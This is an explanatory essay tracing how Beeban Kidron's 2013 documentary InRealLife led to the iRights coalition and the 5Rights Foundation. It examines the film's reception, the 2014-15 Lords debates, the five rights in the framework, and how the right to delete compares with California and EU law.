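# The origins of the 5Rights Foundation: Beeban Kidron, InRealLife and the campaign for children's digital rights

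## The film: InRealLife and its account of teenagers online

The 5Rights Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for the rights of under-18s online, chiefly by pressing for new laws, regulation and technical standards. It grew out of *InRealLife*, a documentary about British teenagers and the internet that the director Beeban Kidron released in September 2013. Making the film led her to propose a set of basic rights for young people online. Issues Online's *The Internet of Things* includes the proposal under its original name, iRights. A coalition formed around it in 2014 and formally launched it in July 2015. The campaign later took the name 5Rights and became a registered charity in May 2018.

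Kidron had been making films for thirty years by the time of *InRealLife*. She directed *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1990) for the BBC, then made features in Hollywood, including *To Wong Foo, Thanks for Everything! Julie Newmar* (1995), and returned to Britain to make *Bridget Jones: The Edge of Reason* (2004). Between features she made documentaries on subjects from artists to religious sects, she said in UK Parliament's *Lord Speaker's Corner* (2023). In the same interview she traced her interest in people who go unheard to a period in childhood when doctors forbade her to speak before a throat operation and a family friend gave her a camera.

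In 2006 Kidron co-founded FILMCLUB, a charity now called Into Film that runs film clubs in schools. According to *Baroness Kidron*, her London School of Economics profile, it started in three schools after she learned that teenage boys were turning away from reading, and more than two thirds of British schools now take part. Kidron believes the charity is why she received a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. She joined in June 2012 as a crossbencher, a member of no party, so she was already a legislator when *InRealLife* came out.

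The campaign that followed rests on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty to which 196 states are party. It gives everyone under 18 rights of their own. In a 2026 podcast interview, Children and Screens' *Why the internet should be made safer for children*, Kidron said these rights cover what children should be free to do (play, take part), what they must have (schooling, health care, a home) and what adults must protect them from (violence, economic abuse). The treaty predates the web, and in SafeToNet Foundation's *The Digital Sweetshop with Baroness Beeban Kidron* (2020), she called the 5Rights work an attempt to say what the treaty means in the digital world.

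### Making the film

Kidron traces the idea for the film to a scene in her kitchen. In *The kids aren't alright*, a British Film Institute interview from the time of the release, she described six teenagers there. One was playing a game, one was at a computer, and four sat squashed together on a sofa looking at their phones. Nobody was talking. It did not trouble her that teenagers had nothing to say to adults, but she wondered whether it was all right that they had nothing to say to each other, or whether they were deep in conversation with people she could not see. When she retold the story to Children and Screens thirteen years later, she described four girls instead of six teenagers and placed the scene in 2012, when phones had become cheap enough for adults to hand them to children. The earlier account is probably more reliable on these details, though they matter little.

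Kidron found her subjects by taking a camera onto the street and asking young people about the internet, by following up friends of friends, and by posting a tweet. For one sensitive topic she already knew what kind of story she wanted, and she spoke to dozens of people before one agreed to appear. The Arts Desk's *'Always on, never alone'* describes the film as dividing its time between the bedrooms of five teenagers and the people who built the internet or study it. Its themes include pornography, sexual exploitation, gaming, bullying and a relationship conducted online, and several of the young people who speak are under 18. In *'The only time that's mine'*, written for the *London Review of Books*, Jenny Turner calls a crowd scene one of the best things in the film. In the scene, a YouTube performer visiting London tweets an invitation to his followers, about a thousand turn up in Hyde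 Park, and the police have to break up the gathering.

Parents hardly appear in InRealLife, apart from one bereaved couple. Kidron told the BFI that this was deliberate. She thought that putting parents on screen would turn the film into a discussion between them and her about good and bad parenting. She wanted to hear teenagers speak for themselves, and parents would be in the film's audience.

Experts make the film's wider argument. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, says at the start that adults gave children these devices and told them to use them before working out whether they were safe. Others include Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, and the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares Facebook to a casino. Google, Facebook and YouTube all declined interviews, according to GamesRadar+'s *InRealLife review*, whose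 reviewer felt the film was a little incomplete without them. Their absence matters more than the reviewer suggests, because much of Kidron's case concerns what such companies intend, and viewers hear about that from other people.

The BFI Film Fund backed InRealLife and Studio Lambert produced it. It premiered at the Toronto International Film Festival and opened in British cinemas on 20 September 2013 with a 15 certificate. Kidron had not seriously considered a television series, although far more people would have seen one. She wanted slow cutting, long answers and an audience that could not wander off. She also expected more people to talk about the film than watch it, and this was broadly how it had its effect.

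### The argument

Kidron was disappointed with what the internet had become, but she told the BFI that she still believed in its early promise of open communication without gatekeepers. Its designers had built it for small networks in which all users were equal, and then, in her account, a few very powerful companies took it over for commercial ends. Teenagers interested her because they had grown up entirely with this commercial internet and had no experience of an earlier one to compare it with.

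By 2026 Kidron's emphasis had shifted. She told Children and Screens that the trouble lay partly in the original idea, since a technology that treats all its users as equals treats a child as an adult. This explanation is compatible with her earlier one but harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if no company had a bad motive.

The film centres on what companies do with their control. Kidron uses the phrase *reward technology* for design features that hold users' attention and discourage them from leaving. She explained the idea to parents in a guest post on the forum Mumsnet three days before the film's release (KateMumsnet, *Our children are growing up online*, 2013). A phone buzzes or beeps, and the user responds, gets a message or another round of a game, and feels drawn to continue. Companies use the data from this activity to sell advertising, so they have a reason to keep the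 user there. In a talk at the London School of Economics that November, she described social media users as working for the companies without pay. Anuradha Santhanam, who reported the talk in *The harm of digital pornography in real lives* (2013), objected that people also join these sites because they want to fit in, and that the internet did not create that wish.

In the KateMumsnet post, Kidron also traced the mechanism to the brain, writing that it releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, every time it senses something new, and that the urge to look at a phone is as great as the urge for a cigarette. She cited no study for either claim. As worded, the first would apply equally to turning the page of a novel, so it is not enough on its own to show that phones are addictive. She also gave no source for her figure that people in Britain look at their phones 150 to 200 times a day, and by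 the November talk the range had widened to 150 to 300.

The commercial half of the account is stronger. A company that makes its money from advertising gains when people stay longer, but to establish whether its designers set out to create a compulsion, one would need to know what people inside the company knew and wanted. Kidron has never softened her claim that the compulsion is deliberate. In 2026 she told The Nerve, a news site, that compulsion is the whole purpose of the design, and she told Children and Screens that courts had begun to ask the companies what they knew about harm to children and when.

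If the design works as she describes, advising teenagers to use their phones less will have little effect. Kidron said that the teenagers in her film were not entirely in control of their behaviour, and she compared telling them to stop with telling a smoker to give up. She added that adults who saw the film often recognised themselves in it, but she had looked only at the young because she thought viewers would then see their own responsibilities more clearly. She was scathing about ministers and companies who left the problem to parents, who could hardly regulate something their children carried in a pocket.

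From there Kidron arrives at a *duty of care*, the obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. She argued in a promotional interview that even if a libertarian would let adults choose for themselves, society has already decided that it owes the young more than that. In this 2013 version, the duty belongs to society as a whole. Extending it to companies requires a further step, that whoever controls the design is best placed to change it. Kidron took that step when she complained that the large companies accepted no responsibility for safety, and the BFI's interviewer understood the film as a call to regulate them.

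### How critics received it

Reviews were mixed. Rotten Tomatoes counts 46 per cent of 13 critics' reviews as favourable. Mark Kermode of the *Observer* gave the film three stars out of five and thought that Kidron had avoided the charge of parental paranoia by talking directly to young people. Turner admired the long, sensitive interviews and was glad that teenagers could speak so openly about difficult things. She was less impressed by the pundits' soundbites, which she found overstated, and by Kidron's show of surprise that "the cloud" is made of warehouses and wires. Her nine-year-old son, who watched a cut version with her, had not known this and was struck by it.

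Kim Newman's review for the film magazine *Empire*, *InRealLife Review*, called the film dense and serious-minded but closer to a pitch for a series than a coherent thesis. Donald Clarke was harsher in his *Irish Times* review, *InRealLife*. He accepted that the experts were well chosen and that Kidron had handled the interview with the bereaved parents with restraint. But he wrote that elsewhere she pressed her own agenda on her subjects, especially a young man she seemed determined to make admit that he was addicted to games.

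Milena Popova made the most developed criticism in *InRealLife, a documentary by Beeban Kidron*, a review for the magazine of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group. Popova argued that young people bullied each other and wasted time in ways that annoyed adults long before the internet, and that Kidron had presented such social problems as technical ones. In Popova's view, this invites technical fixes, which rarely address the cause and can do damage of their own. Popova also complained that the film's experts talked about addiction without citing a single peer-reviewed study, and that only one of the five young people was female. Kidron had said in interviews that she met poets, bloggers and YouTube artists during her research, but none of them appeared in the final cut.

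Popova agreed with Kidron that private companies own almost all of a medium on which everyone now depends. But she objected that this concerns people of every age, and that Kidron had reduced it to a story about advertisers and teenagers. Kidron's appeal to the duty of care partly answers this objection. It explains why one might start with children, whom the law already treats differently, but not why one should consider only them.

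In a review for the online magazine *spiked*, Alka Sehgal Cuthbert credited Kidron with avoiding the sensationalism usual in films on the subject but faulted her for a conventional view of the dangers. Sehgal Cuthbert's best evidence was the film's editing. A researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in the film that young people need problems and failures to develop, and that overprotecting them may do more harm than anything they see online. Kidron does not pursue the point, and places it beside the interview with the bereaved parents, whose grief would make any academic argument sound callous. Sehgal Cuthbert also thought that most of the teenagers came across as thoughtful and fairly ordinary, which did not fit the menacing music.

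Several reviewers found the film's alarm familiar. Liam Lacey of the *Globe and Mail* was reminded of earlier panics over comic books and rap lyrics. According to The Currency's *An encounter with a baroness*, Peter Bradshaw of the *Guardian* found the film watchable but too close to moral panic, and asked whether people had not said the same of television and rock and roll. When the BFI put a similar point to Kidron, she replied that people had to walk into a room and turn on the television, whereas the phone holds their letters, photographs, homework and banking, and is the first and last thing they look at each day. "We live within it; we don't watch it from afar," she said. This is a good reason to think that the internet reaches further into a childhood than television did, but it doesn't show how much harm the internet does, which was what the reviewers doubted.

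Jack Orlik (2013), in *InRealLife gives a perverse account*, a comment piece for the *Independent*, objected that Kidron had gathered the most extreme departures from normal teenage life and presented them as the new norm. Kidron maintained that at least one of her subjects saw himself as ordinary and knew dozens of others who behaved as he did. But a teenager's impression of his friends is weak evidence about a whole country, and Kidron's selection of subjects makes it weaker, since she searched for some of the stories she wanted and left out others she came across. Five cases chosen this way can establish that certain things happen, show in some detail how they feel, and suggest a cause worth testing. They cannot show how common the experiences are, or whether the same young people would have fared better without a phone.

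Describing typical teenagers requires a sample chosen without regard to what it will show. A study reported in the University of Oxford's *UK teenagers without the internet are 'educationally disadvantaged'* came closer to this. Between 2008 and 2011, Rebecca Eynon, Chris Davies and their colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 randomly selected households and regularly interviewed more than 200 teenagers and their families. They concluded that the benefits of online technologies far outweighed the risks. The study is a much better guide than the film to the typical British teenager of those years. But its fieldwork ended before 2012, when Kidron says adults began to give smartphones to children, and technologies that benefit teenagers overall can still seriously harm some of them. Her claim about reward technology needed a different kind of evidence, from inside the companies.

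Few people in power took up the film's argument at first. Kidron told the UK Parliament interviewer that she took what she had seen to politicians, technology companies and children's rights organisations, and that they treated her as a middle-aged woman who did not understand the new rock and roll. She has not directed a film since. She credits her seat in the Lords with giving her a platform to make the argument again.

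## From film to campaign: the iRights coalition and its launch

On 16 January, in the Lords' *25th Anniversary of the World Wide Web Debate* (2014), Kidron argued that the web now made its money by harvesting information about its users, and that the law let a vast industry own the intimate details of children in perpetuity. She compared this to putting their bedrooms up for sale on eBay. She wanted a regulatory framework to protect young people from the routine collection of their data, but she mentioned no campaign or list of rights. Peers declare relevant interests when they speak, and she declared only that she had recently made a documentary about teenagers and the net.

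Ten months later she opened another Lords debate, and this time she declared an interest as one of the founders of iRights.

### When the campaign began

Later accounts put the campaign's start earlier. The 5Rights Foundation's website dates it to 2012, when Kidron was investigating the impact of technology on children, and the foundation's recent page *Childhood Redrawn* repeats the date. According to Kidron's LSE profile, she published the framework, the short document setting out the five rights, in 2013. The two dates are compatible with each other, since a campaign can start before it publishes its framework, but neither fits the records of the time.

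Kidron was campaigning in a loose sense in 2013, when she published *We have abandoned our children to the internet* (2013) in the *Guardian* a week before the film opened. But no organised campaign, draft of rights or use of the name iRights has turned up from that year, including in the BFI interview, other publicity for the film and Santhanam's report of the November talk. Kidron may have had a private draft, but there is no known record of one.

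The surviving iRights framework is evidence against a 2013 date. Its footnotes cite a 2014 report by the children's charity NSPCC, a remark Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, made on 14 May 2014, and a young person's version of the document from October 2014. It also says the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was adopted twenty-five years earlier, which again points to 2014. Much of the framework's wording was circulating by 20 November 2014. In the debate that Kidron (2014) opened that day, the crossbench peer Baroness Grey-Thompson read out a sentence that appears almost unchanged in the surviving text and referred to the document's fourth section by number.

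By then iRights already had more than 100 signatories, which must have taken some time to collect. A blog post of 14 December, *iRights* (2014), still described it as "a new move". When the coalition published its report in July 2015, it referred to a year of research. This evidence suggests that the campaign started around the middle of 2014. The foundation's date of 2012 makes sense as the year Kidron became curious about the subject, and 2013 is the year of the film, but 2014 is a better founding date for the campaign.

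### The Lords debate of November 2014

The debate fell on the treaty's 25th anniversary. Berners-Lee had proposed the web in 1989, the same year as the treaty, and Kidron built her speech on the coincidence. She said that technology had since transformed the experience of childhood, but that adults still had the same duty to look after children. The digital world offered infinite possibility, she said, "but it was not designed with children in mind".

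Kidron concentrated on Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects a child's privacy and reputation. Children give away personal information as they shop, play and study online, and their phones may record where they were at the time. Each item may be harmless, but an algorithm can combine them into a profile of a young person who is still developing, for unspecified purposes and with no end date. Children experiment and change their minds, and Kidron called change a requirement of childhood, not a fault. A profile keeps a record of what they were like earlier, without the context. She conceded that gathering data on this scale was arguably lawful, but thought society had the balance wrong.

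This argument is stronger than the one she made about dopamine when the film came out, because it holds even if phones are not addictive. Her evidence of harm was weaker. She cited surveys in which between a quarter and a third of young people online had been upset by what others posted or shared about them. Other users caused that harm, so the surveys offer little evidence of what a company's profile does to a child. In the *Queen's Speech Debate* (2015) the following June, she posed a more relevant example as a hypothetical question. One member of a household looks up a disease, the search is linked to everyone who shares the connection, and years later a young person has trouble getting a job or a mortgage.

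The speech was also more positive about the internet than the film had been. Kidron cited the charity YoungMinds on the thousands of young people who find emotional support in online communities. She also quoted Oxford research on how much teenagers miss out on if they have no internet access at home. This was apparently the same research that had found that the benefits of being online outweigh the risks.

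She ended by asking the government to commit to reviewing how to implement every relevant article of the treaty in digital settings, with the child's best interests as a primary consideration. She also requested help for parliamentarians, several of whom had told her they knew too little about technology to speak.

Those who did speak often had other concerns. Lord Framlingham wanted a way to control what the youngest children could see. Baroness Benjamin spoke mainly about pornography and abuse, and asked for parents to have the right to know what data companies store about their child. The iRights framework would give that right to the child. Although the two demands overlap for a six-year-old, they can conflict when a fifteen-year-old wants privacy from her parents.

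Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth (2014) replied for the government in *UN Convention on the Rights of the Child*. He praised Kidron warmly but did not commit to the review. He offered her and the signatories a meeting with officials, and invited campaigners to the next meeting of the UK Council for Child Internet Safety, where government, companies and charities worked together. He said his department would also consider a separate digital item in its checks of new policies against the treaty. The government believed industry self-regulation was best because rules could not keep pace with the technology. He added that a child learns to ride a bicycle partly by falling off, and that the same logic should apply online.

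Kidron had asked for regulation in January and for a review in November, and had obtained neither. iRights emphasised what the government had offered. Its account of the debate, published by Internet Matters as *Why we need an urgent look at children's rights online*, lists the invitations under the heading "Action agreed by Government" and omits the review she had requested. Internet Matters was a campaign by the big British internet providers to teach parents about filters and other controls, so the coalition was already in contact with part of the industry.

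In June 2015 Kidron went further, telling the Lords that the government should press for a new protocol to the treaty, setting out how children's rights apply in digital environments. Drawing on the film's argument about reward technology, she said that age ratings were not enough because a site with innocent content could still use the small random rewards that keep gamblers at slot machines. She argued that Parliament had to begin deciding how much compulsion, data gathering and profiling it would accept as ways of steering minors.

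### Who belonged to the coalition

Kidron was described as "one of the founders" of iRights in November 2014 and as "the founder" by the following June. Nobody seems to have named the other founders, and colleagues treated the campaign as hers. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's use of the internet, calls it Kidron's brainchild in *iRights* (Livingstone, 2015). She disclosed that she had joined the campaign's advisory group a few months earlier.

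According to the LSE profile, Kidron consulted academics, charities and parliamentarians on the draft, along with a few technology company employees who preferred to stay anonymous. The employees' help matters because the film had offered no evidence from inside the companies, but readers cannot tell what they contributed or how much they knew.

Two peers with careers in technology gave the campaign credibility. Baroness Lane-Fox had co-founded the travel site lastminute.com. Baroness Shields had worked at Google, Facebook, Bebo and AOL and was then the Prime Minister's adviser on the digital economy. Bourne called both of them trustees of iRights, but he may have used the word loosely, since the campaign did not become a registered charity until 2018. Shields told the Lords only that iRights had asked her to participate. Her speech that day was mostly about child sexual abuse and the companies'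 efforts against it, whereas Kidron's complaint was about data.

Kidron named the National Children's Bureau, UNICEF UK and the Children's Rights Alliance for England as signatories that had supplied briefings for the 2014 debate. By July 2015 the National Children's Bureau, a children's charity, was hosting the coalition.

Children took part from an early stage. The first groups were aged 11 to 14 and came from Girlguiding UK and several schools in North London, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *If you're under 18, 5Rights is for you*, which sets out their views under the five rights. Some comments sound like children talking, such as "They suck you in", about games and social networks, but others are very close to the adult document. One young contributor warns that technology may be pulling further ahead of what her generation can do with it, and the framework makes the same point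 in almost the same words. The phrasing suggests that the children were probably working from an adult draft, though the adults may have borrowed the sentence from a child. Working from a draft would be a reasonable way to consult children, but it would give them a smaller part than the LSE profile does, which describes their voices as central to the final framework. In March 2015 Livingstone described a further consultation of young people, the youth juries, as only just starting.

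### The launch

Kidron formally launched iRights on 28 July 2015 at the Royal Society of Arts in London. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *iRights launch* (2015) records that Shields and Anne Longfield, the Children's Commissioner for England, joined her. Shields, one of the campaign's early supporters, had become Minister for Internet Safety and Security since the 2014 debate.

The press release, which survives as E-Safety Support's *iRights Initiative Launches to Empower Young People Online*, claims nearly 200 signatories from government, business, technology and children's and civil society groups. That is almost double the figure of eight months earlier, but it includes both individuals and institutions, so it does not show how many organisations had joined. The coalition's report found that young people thought games and social networks took up an unhealthy amount of their time, doubted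 that apps deleted data when they claimed to, and wanted helplines available to everyone online. The release does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how widely children shared these views.

Longfield announced a taskforce on growing up digital. Earlier that month, Scotland's First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, had signed the framework and launched a commission on applying it. Shields said the government was using iRights in education, business and its own services, which Kidron welcomed as the government's endorsement. The Independent's *iRights*, crediting the *Daily Mail*, went further and reported that Kidron was leading government plans to encourage delete buttons on websites and expiry dates for under-18s' data. As a crossbencher, Kidron was not leading government plans, and Shields did not promise a law at the launch.

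In WiredGov's *iRights Campaign gathers momentum* (2015), Charlotte Holloway of the technology trade body techUK responded politely to the campaign but did not pledge techUK's support for the five rights. She said that the lawyers' report discussed at the event raised important issues and that techUK's members looked forward to further dialogue. Most of her statement praised what companies were already doing voluntarily, such as providing free filters on home broadband.

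Three weeks later the lawyer Pippa Allsop (2015) objected in the *Solicitors Journal* that young people learn responsibility best through hard experience. Bourne had made much the same point with his bicycle example. Kidron's worry about permanent records is a partial answer, since a mistake made online, unlike a fall from a bicycle, can still be visible to an employer ten years later.

### What companies signed, and who paid

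Sky, Barclays, the British Board of Film Classification, the Southbank Centre and Freeformers, a digital skills company, pledged support and planned their own initiatives. Allsop also lists Microsoft and the charities NSPCC and Save the Children as supporters.

Signing the iRights framework committed a company to rather little. Signatories agreed to advocate for a better digital world for under-18s by reviewing their own policies on digital content and technology in light of the five rights. The framework set no deadline for the review, did not require signatories to publish it, and had no penalty for leaving a problem unfixed. Barclays said publicly that it was working to apply all the principles to its digital services, which was more than the framework required.

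Before the launch, Livingstone asked whether a civil society movement could secure compliance at all, especially where children's rights raised companies' costs or reduced adults' freedoms online. She also wanted an independent evaluation that included children's views. This was a fair demand, since the coalition's members were to review themselves.

The 5Rights Foundation says it has never accepted, and never will accept, funding from technology companies. Corporate signatures do not contradict this, because Microsoft could endorse the five rights without paying the campaign. The launch release names a host and supporters but no funder, and Horizon's *iRights Youth Juries* lists the SHM Foundation as a partner in the work with young people without mentioning money. Nothing in the records of the launch conflicts with the foundation's claim, but for the years before the charity existed, the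 only support for it is the foundation's word.

### From iRights to 5Rights

The coalition kept the name iRights throughout 2014 and well into 2015. Kidron (2015) used it for the five rights in a speech to a United Nations working group on broadband, and it also appeared in a version of the framework revised that September. The name changed between then and January 2017, when the University of Leeds' *Young people call on government for greater digital rights*, a news item on the youth juries' findings, quoted Kidron as the founder of 5Rights. CaSMa's *Submission to House of Lords inquiry on "Children and the Internet"* (2016), written by researchers at Nottingham and posted that October, still referred to "iRights Youth Juries". The change may have come late in 2016, or a partner may only have been slow to adopt it.

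The reason for the name change is less clear. When the SafeToNet Foundation interviewer asked Kidron in 2020 why the organisation was called 5Rights, she recalled being cross that everybody was talking about digital rights when children already had rights under the treaty. This explains the campaign's purpose better than it explains why the *i* was dropped. It also fits poorly with what she told the Lords in June 2015, that iRights supported "the introduction of digital rights" for under-18s. A German organisation concerned with copyright was already using the name iRights, which would have been a practical reason to change, but there is no evidence that it was the reason.

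Some sources now use the new name for the iRights period as well. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights Framework* (2024) has the same text as the iRights document with the name replaced. The UK Safer Internet Centre's report of the launch, dated the morning after, has iRights in its headline and 5Rights everywhere else, so somebody must have edited it later. 5Rights Foundation's *Youth juries* credits the foundation with commissioning the juries in 2015, three years before the charity existed.

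## The five rights: what the framework asks for

The framework is four pages long under either name. Each right has a short claim, several paragraphs of reasons and a closing passage that begins "It must be right". The coalition objected to a public debate in which people had to choose between giving children freedom and protecting them. It argued that adults balance the two offline by giving children clear rights, and it wanted the same for technology.

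### The right to remove

The first right is to easily edit or delete anything one has created, on every internet service. The coalition gave the same reason Kidron had given the Lords, that the record of a child stays the same as the child grows up and changes. When Kidron presented the five rights to the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body, in September 2015, she added that deletion was not only for misdeeds, because a child also has a right to privacy and to a history of her own making.

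Companies would have to provide a clearly signposted way to delete content. The coalition called the right "unqualified", but it covers only what the child made. If a 15-year-old posts a photograph of herself and a friend copies it to his own page, she may delete her post without giving a reason. She has no automatic right to delete his copy, because the coalition wanted her rights balanced against freedom of speech in such cases, but she should have an easy way to dispute it without going to court. If she took the picture herself, she may own the copyright, but enforcing it would mean going to court. As one reader commented at The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a publishing blog, a victim can win such a case and still suffer lasting damage.

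The coalition did not say who would settle the dispute, how quickly, or what would happen to the photograph in the meantime. Jenny Afia, a privacy lawyer who worked with the campaign, told The Huffington Post UK at the time of the launch that the website should take the disputed material down at once and restore it if the child loses. This would do the friend little harm, but it would also let a 17-year-old suppress an accurate news report for as long as the dispute lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the balance the coalition had in mind.

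It is also unclear whether the girl could still use the right after she turns 18. As worded, the right belongs to children and young people, and ISPreview, a news site about internet providers, assumed that adults could not use it. International Business Times' *Government backs campaign allowing 18-year-olds right to delete embarrassing online past* described a scheme for people aged 18 and over to delete embarrassing material from when they were younger. The second reading fits the coalition's reasoning better, since much of the harm from a 15-year-old's mistakes comes when she is looking for work as an adult.

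### Knowledge, safety, attention and skills

The right to know covers who holds or profits from a young person's information, what they use it for, and whether they copy, sell or trade it. The coalition complained that ticking boxes taught children that their information was worth little. Companies would have to write any terms aimed at young people so that a typical minor could easily understand them. Companies could ask for personal data only from children able to understand what handing it over meant.

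The framework promises that children can know about a sale of their data, but not that they can stop it. Kidron's version for the Broadband Commission added "meaningful control" over how companies copy and sell the data. The framework's condition about understanding is stronger. A typical six-year-old has no idea what a company might do with her data, and the coalition did not say whether a parent could agree for her. *Children's rights in the digital age*, a briefing by the children's rights organisation CRIN, concludes from the same principle that nobody should ask such a child for personal data online.

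Under the right to safety and support, children should be confident that they will be protected from illegal acts and helped with anything that is upsetting but legal. The coalition thought people too often confused the two. It cited the NSPCC's finding that more than a quarter of secondary school children on social networks had been upset in the past year, and that more than a tenth of those were upset every day. Kidron told the Broadband Commission that most of what disturbs young people online is legal, and that the help available is often slow, hard to find and underfunded.

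The coalition accepted that no child can be entirely safe. It wanted children to learn to manage risk, with adults giving more or less help according to age and maturity, much as they hold a small child's hand to cross the road. It wanted "all parties" to contribute to shared systems of support, but did not assign tasks to any particular company, school or ministry.

The fourth right is called "informed and conscious use" in the 5Rights Foundation version and "informed and conscious choices" in the iRights version, and Livingstone also called it the right to agency. Under this right, young people should be free to reach creative places online and able to leave them easily. The main reason given is Kidron's argument about reward technology. In the closing passage, the coalition called on designers to weigh their commercial aims against children's need to engage and disengage, although the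 right's names suggest that the young person must do the choosing.

This right has a limit when it comes to filters. Safety software often misjudges pages, and the coalition did not want it to block young people from valuable parts of the internet in the name of protecting them.

As evidence of harm, the coalition cited European research on excessive internet use and wrote that children were missing sleep and skipping food because of the internet. Such research can show that some children stay up late online, but more evidence is needed to show that reward technology keeps them there rather than the company of their friends. In *What are children's media rights?*, the media scholar David Buckingham (2019) found the notion of addiction unhelpful here and thought that emotion inevitably drives much of people's use of social media, as it does their friendships offline. The framework does not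 use the word "addiction", although the press release for the launch does. Buckingham's point about emotion is harder to answer, since a teenager may know how an app holds her attention and still want to see who has replied.

The last right, to digital literacy, is mainly a demand on schools. Young people should learn to make websites, apps and games as well as use them, to understand the motives of the companies behind them, and to look after their own reputations. The coalition drew on research that found many young people had a limited digital understanding, despite being called "digital natives". Kidron similarly argued that being able to type fast on a phone does not put a child in control.

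The coalition set no limit on this right, but teachers' digital skills were a practical limit. In the 2014 Lords debate, Kidron quoted an expert's evidence that computing teachers felt underequipped for the new curriculum, and she wanted teachers of every subject to be confident in their digital skills. Bourne replied that the government was spending £3.6 million over two years on materials and support for new teachers, but the training courses were voluntary.

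### What kind of rights they are

The coalition wrote that these rights reflected several international treaties and the existing laws of many countries, and that it had brought them together in language more people would understand. In the 2014 debate Kidron relied on Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, as well as Article 19, on protection from violence and abuse, and Articles 28 and 29, on education. These articles give fairly direct support to the rights to remove, to safety and to literacy. The right to conscious use has a less obvious source. The most likely is the Convention's protection against economic exploitation, which Kidron cited at the Broadband Commission in arguing against the gathering of children's data.

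Even where the match is close, someone has to turn a general principle into a specific duty. Article 16 protects a child from arbitrary interference with her privacy, but it does not mention deleting online content. The treaty is also addressed to states, as Livingstone pointed out, whereas the framework is meant for companies, parents and teachers as well. The framework has no legal force of its own, so if a website refused to delete the 15-year-old's photograph, she would have to find an ordinary law that helped her.

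The law firm Schillings, where Afia was a partner, looked for such laws in 2014 and 2015. Its lawyers went through consumer legislation, two decades of data and telecommunications rules and at least a dozen Acts of Parliament. The firm published its findings on the day of the launch as *iRights: The Legal Framework*. In the release published by E-Safety Support, Afia said that the law of England and Wales broadly supported the five principles but that people were not applying it.

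Kidron gave the Lords two examples from the firm's briefing in June 2015. Under section 7 of the Data Protection Act 1998, anyone could ask a company for the reasoning behind a decision made by automated means. Few young people did, because they would have had to know the law existed, then approach each website and challenge each decision separately. Section 5 of the Defamation Act helped a victim to identify an anonymous poster. But if the poster would neither come forward nor take the material down, the victim had to go to court, and Kidron asked which young person had the confidence or the money to do that.

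Both examples support Afia's view that the rights existed in law but were of little practical use to a child. A Schillings lawyer wrote in The Huffington Post UK that even the firm had taken some time to pull the different laws together, and that children had no standard way to flag a problem quickly. Afia did not want "a nation of teenage litigators". She thought websites could do much of what was needed with a simple remove button, and Schillings planned to write guidelines for them.

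"Broadly supports" is imprecise, however. The examples Kidron and Afia gave in public concerned data, defamation and intellectual property, and neither of them named a law that would have restrained reward technology. Schillings was also working with the campaign and had an interest in showing that privacy law was useful. In evidence for the House of Lords Communications Committee's *The internet* (2018), Afia recalled concluding in 2015 that children needed only better use of existing laws. She said she would have answered differently by 2017. New data protection legislation then persuaded her that the law was once again sufficient.

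### How the right to remove compares with deletion laws

California had already passed a law in 2013, effective January 2015, that lets registered users under 18 remove what they have posted or have the operator remove it (California, 2016). It applies to services directed at minors and to those whose operators actually know that a minor is using them. Operators must explain how to remove a post and warn that removal may not be complete.

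In California, the 15-year-old could therefore take down her own photograph but, as under the framework, would have no automatic right over her friend's copy. Unlike the framework, the Californian law gives her no way to dispute that copy. It is also weaker on her own post, because an operator can comply by hiding the photograph from other users while keeping the file on its servers. The coalition wanted services to "fully remove" such content. The law also doesn't cover anything the minor was paid for.

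The right to erasure in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the GDPR, belongs to adults as well as children and covers personal data about someone, whoever posted it. The girl could ask the website to erase the friend's copy too, because it is still a picture of her. She would need one of the grounds in Article 17, for example that she had withdrawn the consent the company relied on, or that it had collected the data when offering an online service to a child. A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that she wants links and copies erased. Her request can fail if keeping the picture is necessary for freedom of expression.

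The regulation's introductory text makes clear that someone who consented as a child can still ask for erasure as an adult. According to guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, such a request is more likely to succeed than one about data the person supplied as an adult. Getting data erased should be as easy as handing it over, so a company that never asked a child for identity documents should not usually demand them before deleting the data.

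In the 2014 Lords debate, Kidron called the right to remove "a lot less ambitious" than the "right to be forgotten", which the European Court of Justice had recognised that May in a case about Google. This is true of material that other people publish, but for a child's own posts the framework goes further than European law, because it makes the right unqualified. In 2015 the International Business Times noted the similarity to California's law, but there is no known evidence that the coalition took its idea from there, or that the framework influenced the European regulation.

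### Objections and replies

Most public criticism concerned the right to remove, especially its effect on young people's sense of responsibility. Allsop argued that under-18s would post whatever they liked if they knew they could erase it, which could make online bullying worse. The Independent's comment piece *Giving children 'iRights' to delete what they put online sends the wrong moral message* similarly argued that teenagers filter what they post because they fear a backlash later in life, and would stop if that fear were removed. It gave the example of Mhairi Black, elected to Parliament at 20, whose opponents dug up her teenage tweets without damaging her campaign.

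Paris Brown, by contrast, gave up her post as youth police and crime commissioner for Kent in 2013, aged 17, after the press found tweets she had written some years before. Two cases do not establish how forgiving employers and voters are. Black's case also fits poorly with the argument, because if old posts do no harm, fear of them will not restrain people much.

Charlie Rapple, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen post, at first agreed with the critics that young people should stop putting sensitive things online. Then she remembered that she had learned to manage her own privacy settings by making mistakes, and decided it was fair to let others correct their mistakes while they learned. A teacher replied that some of her poorest students could barely cut and paste and didn't know privacy settings existed. These students would need a way to delete things more than anyone.

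Neither Allsop nor the Independent's writer offered evidence that deletion makes teenagers reckless, although Facebook already let users delete old posts. Allsop's point about bullying is stronger, because a bully could post something cruel, wait until the victim had seen it, and delete it before a teacher looked. The coalition made no exception for this, and its demand for full removal seems to prevent a service from keeping the evidence. California's weaker rule would serve the victim better here, because it lets the operator hide the post but keep the file.

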